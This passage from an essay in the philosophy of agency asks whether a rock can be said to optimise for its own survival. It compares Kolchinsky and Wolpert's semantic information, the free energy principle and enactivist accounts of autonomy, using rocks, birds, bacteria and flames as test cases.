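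The observer can avoid this by always using the largest regulating set, which contains every pair from which the rock will stay whole forever. The rock then usually has the same belief at every temperature, that nothing will ever break it. The creature keeps its beliefs about the parasol even under its largest regulating set, because a pair that puts it in the sun is never in the good set.

But this remedy fails for a rock in a campfire. A very hot rock may crack if somebody throws cold water on it, whereas a cool one will not. The hot rock therefore "believes" that no cold water is coming, while the cool rock's beliefs allow for it. The belief varies with the rock's state even under the largest regulating set, but this variation doesn't help keep the rock whole.

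We can see the difference by holding each system's state fixed. If the creature's state stays at "left", its parasol soon stops shading it, whereas a rock whose temperature stays at 20 °C is at least as safe as before. P should therefore require that the system's survival depends on how its states vary, not just that they vary.

The interpretation should also concern the system's real environment. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define an agent as a system together with a consistent interpretation of it as having beliefs and goals, but the world in the interpretation need not be the actual one. They point out that even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing hidden states, although these "actions" exist only in the interpretation. An observer who relied on consistency alone could thus credit a rock in a sealed vault with actions that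 affect nothing.

### Information that a system needs to survive

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a way to measure this dependence. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. To measure it, they compare the system's normal future with one in which the relation between the system and its surroundings has been scrambled. A viability function scores how far the system still exists at the end of each future, and the difference between the two scores is the value of the information.

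They apply the idea to rocks. If someone swaps rocks between fields and waits a year, about as many crumble to dust as would have anyway, so the value of information is very low. Hurricanes also score low, even though they need a constant flow of energy from warm sea to cold air. Moving a hurricane to a different patch of equally warm sea makes little difference to it an hour later. But a bird that has hidden food and remembers where is more likely to die within the year if someone moves it to a random environment.

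Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulate an agent looking for food that is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is, which takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Since it can eat food from one place away, it doesn't need to know whether the food is in the second, third or fourth place. Merging those three leaves 1.37 bits, with which the agent does just as well over five steps. Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability by 22.1 bits, about 9.5 times the minimum needed to acquire it.

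The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better with no information. A rock can't go wrong in this way, because it has no response to its surroundings that could be wrong.

One complication, which the pebble beach helps to explain, is that rocks can have semantic information by this measure merely because the weather destroyed the others. Suppose the chalk rocks in a district's wet fields crumbled long ago, leaving equal numbers of chalk rocks in dry fields, granite rocks in dry fields and granite rocks in wet fields. A rock's type then carries about 0.25 bits of information about its field. If someone reassigns the rocks to these fields at random, that information is lost. Each rock has a 1/3 chance of being chalk and a 1/3 chance of landing in a wet field, so one rock in nine is chalk in a wet field and crumbles.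 The rocks' survival therefore depends on the information.

The example relies on what Kolchinsky and Wolpert call stored semantic information, which the system has at the start. They also define observed semantic information, which the system picks up over time and needs in order to survive. The surviving rocks have none of this second kind because they pick up no information about their fields during the year that helps them last. A rock's temperature does carry information about the air, but scrambling that information would ordinarily leave the rock just as intact. A bacterium following sugar does have observed semantic information because it keeps measuring the concentration and needs the results to survive.

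Observed semantic information is the best candidate for P so far, but it gives the self-repairing machine a score of zero, like the rock, because swapping the sealed box between rooms doesn't affect the machine. The score changes if the observer redraws the boundary around the repair arm and treats the circuits as its environment. The arm then has to detect which circuit is broken, and its own power supply may depend on detecting this correctly. It seems reasonable to let P include information about a system's own parts as well as its surroundings.

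Kolchinsky and Wolpert let the researcher choose the boundary, the timescale and the starting probabilities. They suggest that a researcher could do this more objectively by searching for the values that maximise semantic information. *What does it mean to be an agent?* summarises the proposal as saying that an autonomous agent is a physical system with a large amount of semantic information. Such a search might well find the repair arm inside the box.

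The researcher also chooses the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, which is high when the system is likely to be in one of only a few states. The rock scores high because it changes so slowly. They acknowledge that low entropy does not guarantee that a system keeps its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. A sculptor could therefore turn the rock into a statue without lowering its viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend their choice by arguing that a viability function, unlike most utility functions, applies to any physical system, and that nearly every goal requires the system to keep existing. That is a good reason to care about survival, but the rock's high viability shows why we have to test what survival depends on.

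### The free energy principle on stones

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, starts from existence too but draws a much broader conclusion. It applies to anything with a Markov blanket, which here consists of sensory states that carry outside influences in and active states that carry inside influences out. If the thing persists, it must spend most of its time in the states that are typical of it. These states have low surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of their probability. Variational free energy is never lower than surprisal:

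F = D(q ‖ p) − log p(state)

Here q is the distribution over outside states that the thing's internal states encode, and D measures how far q is from p, the correct distribution given the state of the blanket. If the thing is in a state with a probability of 1/8, its surprisal is 3 bits. If D is half a bit, its free energy is 3.5 bits. An observer can therefore describe a persisting thing as reducing its free energy, and its internal states as making inferences about what is outside.

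Proponents do not claim that everything literally makes inferences. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024), in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, call this description a "useful explanatory fiction". They also say that an object is stable as what it is because it persists as that thing, which reverses the familiar explanation that it persists because it is stable. This makes the principle easy to apply to a rock, but the principle starts by assuming that the rock persists, so it can't be used to determine whether the rock does anything to bring that about.

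*On Bayesian mechanics*, a survey by supporters of the free energy principle, accepts that the principle covers stones over a suitable timescale. It describes the principle as vacuously true of all sorts of particles and says that it cannot separate living from non-living things. The survey defends this as a strength, arguing that a principled division would imply a special life force outside ordinary physics. That defence doesn't seem right, because a division can be principled and still be physical. Kolchinsky and Wolpert, for example, separate birds from rocks by what happens when someone moves them, and their method requires no life force.

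According to *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021), Friston and Klaas Stephan said in 2007 that a plant is an open system far from equilibrium, whereas a stone is largely at equilibrium. Being far from equilibrium is not enough to identify self-maintenance, since a hurricane is too. A better example of theirs, retold in *"Feature Detection" vs. "Predictive Coding" Models of Plant Behavior*, compares a snowflake with a bird. Both need a certain range of conditions to exist, but only the bird acts on its surroundings to stay within that range.

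Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, make action part of the theory by distinguishing active particles, which have active states, from inert particles, which have none. An outside observer can learn about a particle's internal states only through its active states, so nobody could observe whether an inert particle minimises free energy. Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example and say the distinction rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind.

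But the distinction does not clearly exclude a rock. Van Es and Kirchhoff argue that a pebble has active states because it releases heat, alters the flow of water and moves its neighbours. They suggest that an observer could treat the molecules on its surface as sensory states, the layer beneath them as active states and the rest as internal states. Heat from the interior can reach the air through both layers. This partition makes the rock an active particle, though probably not one of the "strange" particles that Friston and colleagues think may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour. A strange particle's active states do not directly influence its internal states, whereas heat in the rock's active layer flows directly back into the interior.

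Another way to separate the two is by information length, which roughly measures how varied a system's internal states are. A pebble scores low, but van Es and Kirchhoff imagine adding more and more pebbles to a shingle beach, each responding differently to waves and temperature, until the beach might score about the same as a bacterium. They object that the measure gives only a difference of degree. That would be acceptable, since optimisation also seems to come in degrees, but adding pebbles raises the score without making the beach any better at keeping itself in existence.

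Some critics question whether the blanket is a real boundary. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for building models, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real features of a system. The division of the rock into layers of molecules looks like a Pearl blanket, because the observer could have made the layers thicker or thinner. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, conclude that the free energy principle in its current form is in tension with enactivism, an approach that explains mind and agency through the way living things produce and maintain themselves.

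### Norms that come from self-maintenance

Van Es and Kirchhoff are more optimistic about combining the two, and they take their test for pebbles from enactivism. A system is operationally closed if each of its processes enables at least one other process in the system and depends on at least one other. It is precarious if its processes would stop without the ones that enable them. A system with both properties is autonomous.

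A cell passes the test because its processes form a loop. Its metabolism produces the membrane, the membrane lets the cell control what enters and leaves, and that exchange supplies the metabolism. For the pebble, van Es and Kirchhoff consider the river's flow, the presence of other hard objects, the pebble's transport and its abrasion. The flow moves the pebble, and the flow, the hard objects and the transport all help to wear it down. But abrasion does not enable any of the others, so there is no loop.

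These processes all shape the pebble from outside, and a critic might ask for something that holds it together. A stone arch is a harder case, because each stone stays up only if the others do. A defender of the test can reply that staying up is not a process. That reply doesn't work for a candle flame, whose heat melts the wax, which rises up the wick and burns, producing more heat. Each process would stop without the others, so the flame seems to be autonomous in this sense. Yet it resembles the hurricane, because swapping flames between equally sheltered candles would not affect how long they burn.

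*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires more than closure for agency. An agent must define its own individuality, be an active source of its interactions with its environment, and regulate them according to norms. The paper defines agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself as a result.

When Barandiaran and colleagues discuss individuality, their closest cases to the rock are atomic nuclei and planetary systems. They think that although forces hold these together, an observer still has to decide what belongs to a planetary system. Similarly, chemical bonds hold the rock together, but an observer has to decide whether a loose flake or a patch of moss is part of it. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that agents can't all depend on observers in this way, because the observer is also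 an agent and would need another observer, and so on for ever. This shows that some agents must define themselves, but not that every agent must, since the regress would stop at the first observer who did.

They reject the idea that an agent must supply most of the energy for what it does. A gliding bird seems to be acting when it steers with small movements, even though the wind supplies most of the energy. A pebble in a river also moves with energy from outside, but it makes no adjustments. Their view improves on the 1943 distinction between active and passive behaviour, which depended on where the energy came from.

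Norms matter most for the rock. A bacterium that swims away from sugar is doing badly by a standard that comes from its own need for food rather than from an observer. If the rock crumbles, it has not done anything badly, because its existence never depended on its doing anything well. Barandiaran (2025) holds more generally, in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, that in autonomous systems far from equilibrium, norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria. The warm rock from the terrace reaches an equilibrium when it cools to 20 °C, but it would be no worse off at 12 °C.

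One reasonable way to complete the argument is to say that a system optimises for its own existence only if it responds to changes in itself or its surroundings in ways that make it more likely to survive. The bacterium, the creature under the parasol and the self-repairing machine all meet this condition, but the rock does not. The condition applies only when the target is the system's own existence. A thermostat does nothing to preserve itself and a homing missile destroys itself when it succeeds, but both steer something towards a target.
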